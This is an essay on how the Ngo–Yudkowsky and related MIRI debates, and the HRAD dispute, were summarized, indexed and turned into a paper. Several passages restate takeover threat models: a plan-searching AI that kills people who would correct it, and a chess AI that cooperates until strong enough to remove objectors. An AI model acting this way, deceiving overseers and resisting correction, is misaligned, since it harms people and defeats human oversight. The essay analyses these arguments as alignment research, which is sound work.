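In Ngo and Yudkowsky's first log, many of Yudkowsky's comments are about how strongly Ngo worded his summaries. Ngo wrote that alignment techniques "will not be good enough", and Yudkowsky objected that this was "literally declaring for lying down and dying". Ngo changed the phrase to "very far from adequate" but kept "will". Yudkowsky objected again, because he was describing where people's current choices led, not predicting that they would never make better ones. He accepted the wording once Ngo added "on our current trajectory". In the second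 summary, Yudkowsky had Ngo change "so general" to "by default so general", and "it'll be very hard to" to "I don't currently see how to".

These distinctions matter because someone who thinks Yudkowsky considers failure certain has no reason to ask what he would do differently. Ngo was an unusually careful summarizer and could check his wording with Yudkowsky, but he still needed three attempts to get one sentence right.

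When Ngo asked Yudkowsky to summarize Ngo's position, Yudkowsky replied that he wasn't sure he could do so "in a non-straw way", meaning without making it sound weaker than it was. Ngo therefore summarized both positions himself. Soares also wanted a "before and after" summary, in which Ngo would compare his earlier picture of Yudkowsky's views with his current one. That would have shown readers what the debate had achieved, which is hard to work out from the chat.

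### "Eliezer replied that"

By November, Yudkowsky was unhappy enough with attempts to summarize the debate that he put a request at the top of the first log. He expected many people to learn about the debate from summaries, and similar requests further down had not worked. He asked summarizers to write "Eliezer replied that" instead of "Eliezer's main reply is", and "Eliezer's point in response was" instead of "Eliezer thinks the key point is". He also asked them to describe a scenario as a hypothetical that he sketched in a conversation in September 2021, rather than as a "main scenario".

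He gave two reasons. First, his arguments depend on who he is talking to, because people get stuck on different claims. Years earlier, he mostly had to argue that superintelligence was possible, or that an intelligent machine need not have good goals. People around Open Philanthropy now accepted those claims and got stuck on others. Second, a summarizer who writes "Eliezer replied that" is reporting what readers can see in the log, while one who writes "Eliezer's main idea is" is guessing what is in his head, often wrongly. He added that even this was not necessarily his key reason for asking.

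Yudkowsky had been blunter in September. In the margin of Ngo's second summary, he wondered why Ngo kept treating whatever Yudkowsky "happened to say a sentence about" as the "Key Thing", and offered two explanations that he admitted were uharitable. One was that doing so makes MIRI look like a group of eccentrics obsessed with an unconvincing concept. The other was that it flatters the summarizer, who gets to listen politely while someone else overrates an idea and doesn't have to consider that he may be the one stuck on a side issue. Yudkowsky noted that his own view could be self-flattering in the same way.

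Ngo answered that he had stressed the time machine thought experiment because Yudkowsky had said a time-travel story finally made the idea of optimization click for him, and consequentialism because it kept coming up in their first session. Both choices were reasonable given what Yudkowsky had said. But a subject can dominate a conversation because the other person keeps questioning it, and Yudkowsky said he had talked little about consequentialism until people started arguing with him about it.

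Shah argued for ranking arguments when he sent Yudkowsky a draft summary of the same debate. The draft called one line of reasoning Yudkowsky's "main argument", and Yudkowsky asked him to change it. Shah agreed, but explained in his log with Yudkowsky why a reader would want to know how much depends on an argument. It could be one of several independent reasons for pessimism, so dropping it would change almost nothing. It could be the main reason, with emphases chosen for Ngo, so refuting it would matter a lot. Or it could be something Yudkowsky rarely thought about that had somehow become the topic.

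To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a pessimist believes there are three independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, each with a probability of 80%. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Completely refuting one of them raises that chance to 4%, so the pessimist still thinks a catastrophe is 96% likely. If there had been only one way, refuting it would have ended the argument. A summary that says only "Eliezer replied that" is accurate in both cases, but readers can't tell from it which case applies.

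Yudkowsky is right that a summarizer shouldn't attribute to him a ranking he didn't make. But a summarizer can still openly rank the points as their own opinion, as Shah did in a separate section. He wrote that he wished the debate had spent more time on whether an AI that isn't dangerous could do better alignment research than people, which seemed to him a major crux. Readers who disagree can ignore that opinion without doubting the rest of the summary.

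### What changed in Shah's summary

Shah wrote his draft for the Alignment Newsletter, where he summarized alignment research. In November 2021 he emailed it to Ngo and Yudkowsky, remarking that a conversation is much harder to summarize accurately than a paper. The final version, about 500 words plus his opinion, came out the following January in *Disagreements between alignment "optimists" and "pessimists"* (2022). MIRI also published the emails, so anyone can compare the draft with the final version.

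| Shah's draft | Objection | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's "main argument" | Yudkowsky: these were answers to Ngo's questions | "His argument in this dialogue" |
| Expect catastrophe unless we find a way to constrain the AI's goals | Yudkowsky: this rules out other kinds of solution | Expect catastrophe "by default" |
| Ngo hopes that "narrow AI" can save the world | Ngo: he also means fairly general systems, such as ones that only answer questions | AI without "world-destroying intelligence and agency" |
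| Narrow AI can't destroy the world, because people won't carry out plans that would | Ngo: plenty of people would | Removed |
| AI that relies on shallow rules will probably never be good enough at alignment research | Yudkowsky: AI that was good enough would be dangerous | AI that helps enough to matter is "almost certainly already dangerous" |

The last row shows the most serious correction. In the draft, Yudkowsky's objection to Ngo's plan was that a safe AI would probably be too weak to do the research. In the published version, it is that an AI strong enough to do the research wouldn't be safe. If a fairly simple AI turned out to be good at alignment research, a reader of only the draft might expect Yudkowsky to relax, while a reader of the published version would expect him to be alarmed.

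Shah's mistake was understandable. His draft called Ngo's idea "plausible, but" unlikely, and when Yudkowsky objected, Shah replied that Yudkowsky had described it in the chat as "among the more plausible advance-specified miracles we could get". Yudkowsky did write this, but about an AI that designs molecular machines and never learns enough to notice people. He had said on the first day that alignment research was a more dangerous task than designing such machines. Shah had applied a small concession about one kind of AI to another, which would be hard to notice without searching the transcript.

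A few problems remained. Shah's draft said that training AIs to do impressive things "does not constrain the goals" of their plans. Yudkowsky objected to similar wording in a later sentence because he doesn't think about the problem in those terms. Shah asked whether he should also change the earlier sentence, and what could replace it, since the argument seemed to need something like it. The published version has the original sentence.

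The emails also show that this kind of checking requires asking everyone who took part in the debate. Yudkowsky called one of the points that Shah attributed to Ngo implausible, and Ngo asked whether he meant that the point was wrong or that Shah had misreported it. Yudkowsky said he meant the former, and that he wouldn't presume to say whether Shah had summarized Ngo well.

### MIRI's index

MIRI's index usually summarizes each log in one to three bullet points. These are mostly accurate about what they cover, but they give Yudkowsky's side more room. The three points for the first log mention the discussion of pivotal acts, give Yudkowsky's argument that any such act requires dangerous "consequentialism", and quote Soares's comparison of a plan to a laser. They omit Ngo's argument that an AI might understand the world far better than people do without having large-scale goals.

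MIRI's description of the last log is more misleading, although a neutral one would have been just as short. MIRI writes that Shah and Yudkowsky "discuss factors that make alignment generalize less readily than capabilities". But the two disagreed about whether alignment does generalize less readily, and Shah saw no strong reason to believe it does.

The entry on soft and hard takeoff is better, with a point for each side, so the bias isn't consistent and may come from haste. MIRI's staff also knew Yudkowsky's arguments best and probably found them easiest to condense.

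### Scott Alexander's reviews

Alexander reviewed the first log in *Practically-a-book review* on January 18, 2022. He starts by listing what both men took for granted, which neither the log nor the index does. Both assumed that superintelligent AI is coming, perhaps suddenly, that it could destroy the world, and that AIs are likely to go badly wrong unless someone specifically prevents it. The list is useful to newcomers because those who doubt any of these assumptions will find little in the log to persuade them.

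He also replaces the debaters' vocabulary with two terms. A "tool AI", such as a chess program, does one thing well, while an "agent AI" makes plans to pursue goals. These terms let him state the dispute in one sentence, which is much clearer than anything in the first hour of the log. Ngo hopes that tools can keep getting more powerful without turning into agents, and Yudkowsky doubts it.

The new terms lose some accuracy, though. Alexander tells readers that both sides use "consequentialist" to mean "agent-like". This is fairly close to Ngo's usage but not to Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky had spent much of the second session arguing that the danger lies in the search for effective plans, whether or not anything agent-like does the searching. When Shah's draft mentioned a plan that no "agent" wanted, Yudkowsky said he would never put it that way and would try to talk without using the word "agent".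 Alexander does quote a long passage in which Yudkowsky makes the point himself, so an attentive reader can correct the definition.

Alexander's second review covered Yudkowsky's dispute with Cotra. He published a third, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, in April 2022. In it, he acknowledges that the debate was scattered over several blog posts and chat logs, and says he will summarize it "as if it all happened at once".

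This works very well for someone who wants to know what the disagreement is. According to MIRI's index, Christiano expects AI's impact to grow gradually and predictably. Alexander gives the specific forecast, which is that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now grows roughly 3% a year and doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one requires 100%. So Christiano expects a period of growth that everyone would notice before growth becomes extreme. Alexander also reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff a probability of about one third, which Alexander learned only by talking to him. Christiano's position was therefore closer to Yudkowsky's than the labels "soft" and "hard" suggest.

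Rearranging the debate also creates exchanges that didn't happen. In the review, Yudkowsky asks why progress should keep to its usual pace once AI can speed up thinking a millionfold. Christiano answers that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky's part comes from a 2013 paper, where he was answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a partly imaginary argument, and Christiano's comes from his 2018 essay. The two positions conflict, and Alexander gives the source of the first. But a reader might think they had debated this in 2021 and that Yudkowsky had no reply.

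Alexander adds his own judgments. Christiano convinced him that we can learn little about AI from the jump from chimpanzees to humans, and he noticed that Yudkowsky kept returning to that comparison while arguing that people should stop relying on analogies. He also makes fun of both sides for trading precedents, with nuclear bombs and the Wright brothers on one side and chess programs and the Industrial Revolution on the other. Readers of the logs have to make such judgments themselves, and many would probably welcome the help.

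One reader found Alexander's review of the takeoff debate so clear that they wrote a similar account of the log on technology forecasting for a distillation competition at UC Berkeley. A commenter called the result "much more digestible than the originals". It opens with a brief summary of Alexander's account of the takeoff debate, so anyone who started there would also have picked up any mistakes Alexander made.

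### One claim in three summaries

Following one claim through several of these summaries makes them easier to judge. The claim here is that a plan good enough to hit a narrow, distant target will also resist people's attempts to correct it.

In the transcript, Yudkowsky argues for this with his paperclip-maximizing time machine, in three steps:

1. Some actions really would lead to more paperclips, and killing the people who might interfere is one of them.
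2. That is a fact about the world and doesn't depend on what the machine is like inside.
3. Any search that is good enough at finding actions that lead to paperclips will therefore find that one too.

He says the danger comes from "the search being strong and effective at all". Resistance to correction doesn't require a survival instinct or a mind.

| Summary | What it keeps | What it drops or weakens | What it adds |
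|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's index | Getting around obstacles is part of what makes a plan work, and people's corrections are obstacles | The machine without a mind; Ngo's objections | Soares's laser |
| Alignment Newsletter | Good plans find routes around obstacles; most goals make survival and power useful | The step that connects these, that a person trying to correct the AI is an obstacle | The idea that training doesn't constrain the AI's goals |
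| Alexander's first review | People may try to stop the AI, so it has a reason to get rid of them | The point that no motive is necessary | A chess AI that wants to tamper with its own reward |

MIRI's summary is the closest to the original, mainly because it quotes Soares's notes. Soares labeled the passage about the laser as Yudkowsky's view "as I understand it", and MIRI kept that label. The passage is the hardest of the three to follow for someone who hasn't read the log, because it starts mid-explanation.

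Shah's summary is the easiest to check because he numbers his points, but it changes the source of the problem. In his version, AIs make powerful plans, nobody controls what the plans are for, and most goals lead to seeking power. It seems to follow that an AI with a good goal would be safe. In Soares's version, even a plan with a good goal resists correction, because resisting interference is part of how it reaches any goal. The difference matters if the builders mistakenly think they have chosen a good goal. Shah's optimism rests partly on the hope that AIs will have good enough goals without much effort, so he may have found it natural to organize the argument around goals.

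Alexander tells the most memorable story, about a chess AI that wants to edit its own memory to raise its score forever and cooperates until it is strong enough to remove anyone who would object. He says that neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky is committed to this version. He later describes an infinitely good text predictor that could write out exactly what an evil superintelligence would do, and so must contain an accurate model of one. Both stories put a villain inside the machine, but Yudkowsky had used his time machine thought experiment to get people to stop looking for one. A reader who remembers only the villain could reasonably conclude that an AI without bad motives is safe, which is the conclusion Yudkowsky was arguing against.

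I don't think any of the three summaries is bad. A newcomer could learn from any of them that Yudkowsky expects powerful AIs to resist correction. But someone who wanted to argue with him about the reason would need the transcript, or at least Soares's notes.

### Rice's unfinished table

Issa Rice, who has also studied the dispute over MIRI's HRAD programme, started a wiki table about the MIRI conversations, with one column for summaries and another for "My thoughts". It has rows for three of the twelve logs, and the row for Christiano and Yudkowsky's first debate is empty apart from its title.

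The two finished rows are more detailed than MIRI's index. For the September 14 log, MIRI mentions Ngo's doubts about consequentialism, Yudkowsky's criticism of how effective altruists reason, and his prediction that governments will handle AI badly. Rice lists five topics and usually gives both sides. He reports that Ngo thought Yudkowsky was cherry-picking examples of government failure, and that the two disagreed about what Yudkowsky had got wrong in the debate with Hanson. He also notes that "copy-pasting strawberries" was the least impressive technology that Yudkowsky thought would not arrive before the end of the world.

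Rice found that log frustrating. He thought Ngo and Yudkowsky spent too long on how to reason and not long enough on AI, and that Ngo so rarely stated his own opinions that it was hard to see why he asked his questions. Rice thought Soares had moderated well but wished he had been "more heavy-handed" about keeping them to the subject. Rice identified two cruxes, both of which Soares had raised: whether AI that isn't frightening can end the danger, and whether there will be enough time to study weaker systems before frightening AI arrives.

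The other finished row is about Ngo's written statement of September 25. Rice expected a clear case for optimism but found "a meandering sequence of points", reread it several times, and then tried to reconstruct the argument. In Rice's version, AGI is hard to build, which gives people more time. Meanwhile, narrower AIs keep improving and produce convincing examples of AI going wrong. These examples frighten the United States and China into stopping AI work everywhere except in a joint project. Rice thought Ngo considered this about as difficult as banning chemical and biological weapons.

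In its entry on the same document, MIRI says that Ngo expects narrow AI to become superhuman at many kinds of science, that he is optimistic about training AIs on limited tasks, and that he, Shulman and Yudkowsky discussed cooperation between the United States and China. These points are easy to verify, but they don't explain why Ngo was hopeful. Rice's reconstruction does, although Rice admitted to "reading between the lines" and was still unsure of having understood. Shah had been able to send his draft to the people he was summarizing, and an email to Ngo might have settled whether Rice's reconstruction was right.

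## What does it take to turn a comment dispute into a paper?

Issa Rice left his table of the MIRI conversations unfinished, but he followed another dispute until it became an academic paper. The dispute was about whether MIRI's research on highly reliable agent designs (HRAD) helps to make AI safe. The main public criticism appeared in 2017, the most useful arguments came in comments over the next three years, and the paper came out in 2022. The comments are still online, so readers can check which arguments made it into the paper.

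### What HRAD is, and why Dewey doubted it

The term HRAD comes from MIRI's research agenda. According to *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, the aim is to learn how to design agents that reason well and behave as intended, even in situations their programmers never imagined. HRAD researchers look for cases where the standard mathematical models of an agent fail, and try to repair the models. They mostly don't build AI systems.

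Ordinary probability theory, for example, assumes that you know every logical consequence of your beliefs. A real machine can know the rules of arithmetic without knowing the googolth digit of pi, and it needs a sensible way to bet on the answer. The standard models also place the agent outside its world, like someone playing a video game, whereas a real AI runs on a computer that its own actions could damage. Other HRAD problems concern an agent that must deal with exact copies of itself, or one that must trust a more powerful successor whose thinking it can't simulate.

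The criticism was Daniel Dewey's *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). Dewey led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety. He and others had spent more than 100 hours talking to MIRI and drafting detailed arguments for highly reliable agent design (HRAD), but the drafts didn't seem to capture MIRI's views well and didn't persuade him or his colleagues. He instead gave a simple argument for HRAD. People may be unable to intervene once an AI is capable enough, and even minor design mistakes could then be catastrophic. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason will make many mistakes, so they should develop that account first.

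Dewey accepted much of this but doubted that early advanced AIs would resemble HRAD's models. He said he had found no case of anyone using a description like AIXI, a mathematical account of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, to predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. He gave HRAD a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI if the work reached maturity and people did little other alignment research. He lowered this to 10% after taking other research into account, mainly because he saw more promise in training AIs to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. He still wanted some HRAD work to continue, partly because few other funders were likely to support it.

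Soares's reply in the comments suggests where the 100 hours went. He wrote that MIRI often focuses on kinds of failure that are easy to foresee, and also that it studies logical uncertainty (the problem with the digit of pi) without a particular failure in mind. Dewey was confused because the second statement seemed to contradict the first. Soares answered that a long list of foreseeable failures shapes MIRI's priorities, and that solving one HRAD problem should help somewhat with many of those failures.

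### Momentum, fitness and layers of abstraction

In September 2018, three years before he debated Yudkowsky, Ngo gave the name "realism about rationality" to the assumption he thought lay behind HRAD. A realist about rationality expects intelligence to be more like momentum, which physicists can describe with precise equations, than like evolutionary fitness, which biologists can't describe that way because it depends on an animal's whole body, its genes and its surroundings. Ngo was skeptical of this view.

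Some readers recognized their own disagreement with MIRI in this, but Abram Demski, who did HRAD research at MIRI, did not. More than a year later he commented that he thought rationality was closer to fitness, and that this made little difference to whether people should study it. Nobody can calculate an animal's fitness from a simple formula, but the theory of evolution still explains a lot, and Demski wanted a comparable theory of agents. Shah replied that if you want to know how antidepressants work, you should study animals that take them. For part of this exchange they were arguing about different things, because Shah had taken "evolution" to mean only fitness. He later edited his comments to show where this had happened.

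Shah then restated his argument without asking whether rationality is "real". People build complicated things in layers. Someone who adds two numbers in Python doesn't have to think about logic gates, because each layer behaves almost exactly as the people building on it expect. People can build directly on less precise theories, such as theories of how to run a company, but Shah thought it was very hard to add a further layer on top. He placed AGI two layers above MIRI's theories, since the theories would have to change machine learning, which would then have to produce a safe AGI. He proposed as a crux whether a theory of rationality could be precise enough to support several layers, and guessed that it couldn't.

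Daniel Filan, the host of the AXRP podcast, answered that you can build on an imperfect layer if you know how imperfect it is. If ten layers each work 95% of the time and fail independently, all ten work together only about 60% of the time. But computers keep working even though transistors sometimes fail, because the designers allowed for it. Shah agreed that known margins of error would help, but he doubted that a theory of rationality would ever supply margins narrow enough to be useful.

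Demski also separated two goals that critics tended to merge, building an agent from the ground up and predicting roughly what an agent will do before anyone runs it. He expected researchers to learn how to do the first eventually, but thought any theory for the second would be much more approximate.

Ngo revised his position in the comments too, and came to think the question was whether you can learn much about the AIs people will actually build by studying perfect intelligence. In a note at the top of his essay, he recommends a follow-up comment as a better summary than the essay, so anyone who read only the essay in 2018 read a version he has since replaced.

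### Rice's three "worlds"

Rice worked through these comments in his wiki notes, *Something like realism about rationality*. He broke Shah's argument into three premises, decided it needed a fourth, and then wondered whether he understood what "precise" meant. He also drew a distinction that the commenters had not stated plainly, which was that Ngo seemed to doubt that a mathematical theory of rationality was possible, while Shah seemed to doubt that having one would help.

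In June 2020 Rice posted the results on LessWrong. Because people disagreed about what the dispute was, he described several possible "worlds", each with its own argument for HRAD. We are in a particular world if its argument is MIRI's real reason for doing HRAD and the one critics are disputing, whether or not it is correct. For each world, Rice set out the argument, quoted people who seemed to hold it, and identified the crux.

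| World | What HRAD should produce | Who seemed to hold it | How a critic could reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less confusion about reasoning, even without an exact theory | Yudkowsky, Soares, Bensinger, Demski | Inexact theories don't help to align AI, or other research clears up the confusion better |
| 2 | An exact theory for building an agent from the ground up | Demski | No such theory exists, or it wouldn't help |
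| 3 | An exact theory that predicts how any agent will behave | Probably nobody at MIRI, though critics may have assumed it | No such theory exists |

He then combined the worlds into one formula for the claim that HRAD is the top priority:

A and (B or (C and D) or E)

- A: research on making machine learning safe is not promising.
- B: even an imprecise theory of rationality helps to align AGI.
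- C: researchers can find a precise theory of rationality.
- D: such a theory would help to align AGI.
- E: researchers can find a precise theory that predicts how any agent will behave.

The discussion can stop early if A is false, because the claim then fails, or if A and B are both true, because the claim then holds. Rice also gave an example of how long the argument could take. Suppose people agree, one letter at a time, that A is true, B is false, C is true and D is false. B doesn't support the claim, and neither does "C and D", because D is false. After settling four questions, they still don't know whether HRAD is the top priority, because the answer depends on E.

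The formula helps two people decide where to start. Without it, Dewey and a supporter of HRAD could spend a week discussing whether a precise theory exists (C) before finding that Dewey objects mainly to D and A. In Rice's terms, Dewey's 20% roughly corresponds to the part in brackets, and his reduction to 10% corresponds to A.

But the formula leaves out timing, so someone could accept every term in it and still think that HRAD will finish too late. Shah had asked Demski whether MIRI's theories would arrive soon enough to affect real AI systems. Both were pessimistic, and Demski thought this question was closer to their real disagreement than realism was. He worked on HRAD anyway because he was even more pessimistic about doing without it.

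### What the people he described said

Rice asked supporters and critics which world they thought they were in. Bensinger thought worlds 1 and 2 were about right, but cautioned that he hadn't checked with MIRI's researchers. He didn't think anyone could have a theory that predicts every agent in the critical period when AGI is new. He would instead have described MIRI's case as using mathematics to understand reasoning better and discovering along the way that some of our basic concepts were wrong.

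John Wentworth then wrote that predicting arbitrary agents was his main goal, and that he expected to be able to solve the problem directly. So at least one person held the position that Rice had thought almost nobody held, although Wentworth didn't work at MIRI. This is probably the best evidence that the method worked, because Wentworth had no reason to state his position until someone had written it down without attributing it to anyone.

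The critics' positions were also more complicated than they appear in the table. Ngo said he was very much in favor of becoming less confused and was happy with an imprecise theory, which put him in world 1. He objected to the method, and wanted HRAD to use less logic and more cognitive science. He admitted that his earlier criticisms had sometimes missed what mattered to HRAD researchers, because a critic first had to work out what their position was. Shah said he would not reject everything in world 1. He thought MIRI had done something important by clearing up the idea that people could simply unplug an AGI, because this was directly about safety, and he didn't think HRAD was.

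Another commenter thought Rice had misdescribed all three worlds by starting from HRAD and asking how it would lead to safe AI. The commenter suggested working backward instead, by listing the research that mainstream AI developers will have done by the time they build AGI and then finding the smallest amount of extra research needed to make that AGI safe. On this view, HRAD could be an overwhelming priority if it is a neglected part of that extra research, even if it never produces a complete theory of anything.

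### From three worlds to four arguments

Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, changed the names of the worlds to "deconfusion", "precise specification" and "prediction". They also added "incidental utility", a weaker argument that HRAD is worth something even if other research matters more, which Rice had deliberately left out of his post. The rest of the new material is mostly for outsiders and includes a map of AI safety research, a few short paragraphs on people who doubt that alignment is a problem at all, and a new first condition in the formula, "AI safety matters".

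They also expressed Demski's distinction in logical notation. Let P(*x*) mean that people can satisfactorily understand and predict how an AI system *x* will act. Precise specification requires a theory that makes P(*x*) true for at least one advanced system, which people could then build. Prediction requires a theory that makes P(*x*) true for every advanced system, including those trained by methods nobody understands.

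The paper cites forum comments by Shah, Demski and Wentworth by author and year, just as it cites journal articles. Its appendix quotes four statements about deconfusion in full, including Soares's reply to Dewey. This helps later readers, because few would look for MIRI's reasons in the replies to somebody else's post.

The paper leaves out some of what was in those comments. Rice and Manheim write that there seem to be no arguments specifically against prediction, as opposed to precise theories in general, but a commenter on Rice's post made one. The commenter argued that world 3 was too ambitious because analyzing arbitrary computer code is almost always intractable, and cited Rice's theorem (named after a different Rice). According to the theorem, no program can take every other program and correctly determine whether it has some given behavior. The objection may not refute Wentworth's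 view, since he wanted predictions more like those of a physicist who can describe a gas without tracking each molecule.

The formula also leaves out one doubt about prediction. Rice and Manheim point out that a critic could accept a theory that predicts every agent and still deny that it would help with alignment. They give this doubt its own condition, D, for precise specification, but the only condition for prediction is that researchers can find the theory.

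### Did Manheim answer his own objection?

David Manheim had criticized one of the definitions in Rice's post before he became Rice's co-author. Following Shah, Rice had defined a precise theory as one that "can scale to 2+ levels of abstraction", and an imprecise theory as one that can scale to one level at most.

Manheim replied that every extra level makes predictions worse, however good the theory is. He thought precise theories were better because people can calculate how much accuracy they lose as they move away from them. His example was economists, who know that people aren't perfectly rational but often do better by assuming they are. They can begin to estimate how wrong that assumption is, but they can't tell how errors in a more realistic psychology would affect a whole market.

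Rice and Manheim kept the definition almost word for word but added some qualifications. They quote a programmer's remark that all non-trivial abstractions leak to some degree, and say that theories can be more or less precise. A footnote describes economists' attempts to derive inflation and recessions from the preferences of individuals, and calls this a precise theory to the extent that it succeeded. None of these additions explains how to measure what a theory loses at each level, which was Manheim's point.

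So the paper mostly leaves the objection unanswered, even though the objector is one of its authors. This affects the argument because Shah's case against HRAD depends on counting levels. On Manheim's account, a theory might support several levels if its errors are large but known, and could fail at the first if they are unknown. Filan had made much the same point to Shah with his transistor example. The relevant question would then be whether HRAD can be used to estimate its own errors, which the paper doesn't discuss.

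### What happened to the paper

At least one forum discussion has used the paper. A commenter there said its distinction between building and predicting matched their own, but disagreed that predicting was simply a harder version of building. They argued that designing a perfect chess program is a different task from describing how some arbitrary program plays, which you could attempt without knowing the rules.

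The dispute resumed on LessWrong in February 2026. In *We are confused about agency*, Cole Wyeth complained that HRAD-style researchers use the title phrase partly to show which group they belong to. He thought existing fields already supply most of the necessary concepts, and that researchers should name narrower confusions, such as what it would mean for an AI to reliably accept correction. LessWrong's *agent foundations* page lists 37 comments on the post.

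A reader of the paper would recognize much of the discussion. One commenter compared the field to physics before Einstein, when anomalies in the existing theory pointed toward a better one. Wyeth replied that he saw no reason to expect an elegant theory of agents with limited computing power, which is a doubt about C. He later told another commenter that it is often easier to design something that works predictably than to check whether an arbitrary thing works. The commenter accepted that researchers might not need to understand all or most minds. Rice and Manheim had expressed this difference between precise specification and prediction in symbols four years earlier, but Wyeth's essay doesn't cite them.

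Dewey's original post has stayed relevant longer. A widely read retrospective on alignment linked to it in August 2026. By then the dispute mattered less to MIRI, which Wyeth notes had turned to communicating with people outside the field.

### Who will do this work?

Besides the two authors, 13 people helped turn these comments into a paper by giving feedback on the post or the paper. The Long-Term Future Fund, which funds work on risks such as those from AI, paid for some of the writing. Shah read a draft of the post, commented on the published version, summarized it for his newsletter and read a draft of the paper.

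In *Call For Distillers* (April 2022), Wentworth asked for more people to specialize in this kind of work and described two jobs. An independent distiller explains research that others have published, as Rob Miles does in his videos. An "adjunct" distiller works closely with one researcher or team and regularly writes up their thinking. Wentworth's example was Mark Xu, who had done this for the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano. An adjunct saves researchers time and may help them think, but first has to find a willing researcher or team.

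Wentworth mainly had mathematics in mind. He thought the scarcest skills were inventing good examples and finding the simple idea behind a proof. Rice instead had to work out what a dozen people believed, and some of them weren't sure. A commenter under Wentworth's post doubted that "distilling" was a separate activity in the more conceptual parts of alignment, where progress consists of objections, replies, clarifications and retractions. On that view, Rice was taking part in the debate, and his post did change it by getting Wentworth and Ngo to state their positions.

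Organizers responded quickly to *Call For Distillers*, announcing a distillation contest for students before the end of April. That September, *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* offered a six-week trial program timed to coincide with another competition. AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about AI risk, advertised a four-day event in *Join AISafety.info's Distillation Hackathon (Oct 6-9th)*.

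A later reviewer on LessWrong thought some of the new distillations were great, but had read so many mediocre ones that they now flinched at the word "distillation" in a title. The reviewer pointed out that Wentworth had asked for distillers, but contests and training programs had mostly produced distillations. Writing a good distillation takes a lot of skill, and most of the writers were beginners trying to learn the subject.

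Those beginners may still have spent their time well. One researcher, who began by writing unoriginal explanations for a few months, called it a great way to learn and suspected that the writing had taught them more than it would teach any reader. A contest can therefore help its entrants while making it harder for everyone else to find a good explanation. The entrants also have little reason to keep distilling, since distillers get little credit. Wentworth expected many people to use distillation as a route into technical work.

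The time spent writing an explanation is easier to justify for some ideas than for others. If an explanation takes 100 hours to write and saves each reader two hours, it needs 50 readers to save as much time as it took. An introduction to AI risk will easily have that many readers. A guide to a dispute about decision theory might not, although it could still be worthwhile if one of its readers decides which research to fund.

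It is also unclear who should pay for distillation. Wentworth listed work of his own that he wanted someone to explain, but declined to offer prizes because he didn't want the administrative work. Another commenter had rewritten a chapter of an academic handbook in livelier language, with full credit to its author, and worried that academics would see such work as lazy or close to plagiarism. The new alignment journal plans to have paid reviewers write a short guide to each paper, which may help a little, but only with arguments that somebody has already turned into a paper.

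## Can indexes and AI tools find and summarize an argument in a thread?

Few disputes get the attention that Rice and Manheim gave to HRAD, so newcomers depend on indexes, search engines and AI summaries to find arguments in the others. For example, Soares thinks choosing the right goal is less than a fifth of the alignment problem. He said so in a reply under Matthew Barnett's post about GPT-4, and neither the post's title nor its text mentions this. An index of posts can lead readers to the right page, but they still have to search a long discussion. An index of comments or claims could link directly to the reply.

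### What do the human-made indexes list?

LessWrong sorts its posts with tags. Each tag is a topic, such as agent foundations, with a page that lists posts on it and often starts with a short wiki article. The site's *Tagging FAQ* gives their purpose as linking related content. Users apply the tags and vote on how relevant each one is to a post. According to the *Wiki/Tagging* page, the site's team openly called for volunteers to tag posts in July 2020, and they continued until they had tagged every post that had at least 25 karma. The system was still in use in 2026, when Cole Wyeth's essay on agency appeared on the agent foundations page.

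Under the EA Forum's draft tagging guidelines, users should consider a post "including its comments thread" and add a tag if there is a substantive discussion of the topic, which can be as short as one paragraph. A reader can therefore use tags to find a post where an argument appears only in the comments. But the tag doesn't show which comment contains the argument, so it may not save much time on a post with 200 comments.

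LessWrong also has an annual review, in which users look back at the previous year's posts, mostly in December and January. LessWrong compares this to peer review and uses it to see which posts are still valuable after the initial excitement. Its description of the review, updated in January 2026, lists the posts of 2025 as next on the schedule. The review covers only posts, so someone must turn a comment into a post before it can be reviewed. Turner could review the debate between LeCun and Russell only because Pace had copied it from Facebook into a post.

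AISafety.info comes closest to an index of claims, because each of its pages answers a question. Rob Miles started it as an interactive FAQ about existential risk from AI, and it had 280 answers at the time of *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*. (Stampy is the project's mascot and older name.) According to the site, a global team of specialists and volunteers maintains it, and its copyright notice runs to 2026. An FAQ is useful for learning the usual answer to an objection, but less useful for finding out who raised it, what the other person replied, and whether either of them changed their mind.

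| Index | What an entry covers | Who maintains it | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong tags and wiki | A post | Users and the site's team | In use |
| LessWrong annual review | A post from the previous year | Users, organized by the site's team | Description updated in January |
| AISafety.info | A question | Specialists and volunteers | Online |

### The 2022 catalogue

*A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI*, posted on the Alignment Forum, describes how Kirchner and colleagues tried to catalogue the whole field at AI Safety Camp. They collected 53.6 million words, which would take about 3,700 hours to read at 240 words a minute.

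| Material they counted as alignment research | Items |
|---|---|
| Alignment Forum posts | 2,138 |
| Posts on blogs and personal websites | 1,326 |
| Papers on arXiv | 707 |
| Wiki entries | 582 |
| Transcripts of talks and interviews | 494 |
| Summaries from the Alignment Newsletter | 420 |
| Reports and papers published elsewhere | 372 |
| Books | 23 |
| Total | 6,062 |

The Alignment Forum supplied 35% of these items. The team also collected about 28,000 LessWrong posts, but used them only as a baseline.

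To find the field's main branches, Kirchner and colleagues took the Alignment Forum posts and arXiv papers and sorted them by computer:

1. They took each article's title and abstract. Forum posts often have no abstract, so for those they used the first two to five paragraphs.
2. A language model called SPECTER turned this text into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Texts on similar subjects get similar numbers.
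3. A standard algorithm, k-means, divided the articles into five groups with similar embeddings.
4. The team named the groups after checking who had written the most in each and which words were common.

The resulting groups were agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment. The team admitted that choosing five groups was partly subjective.

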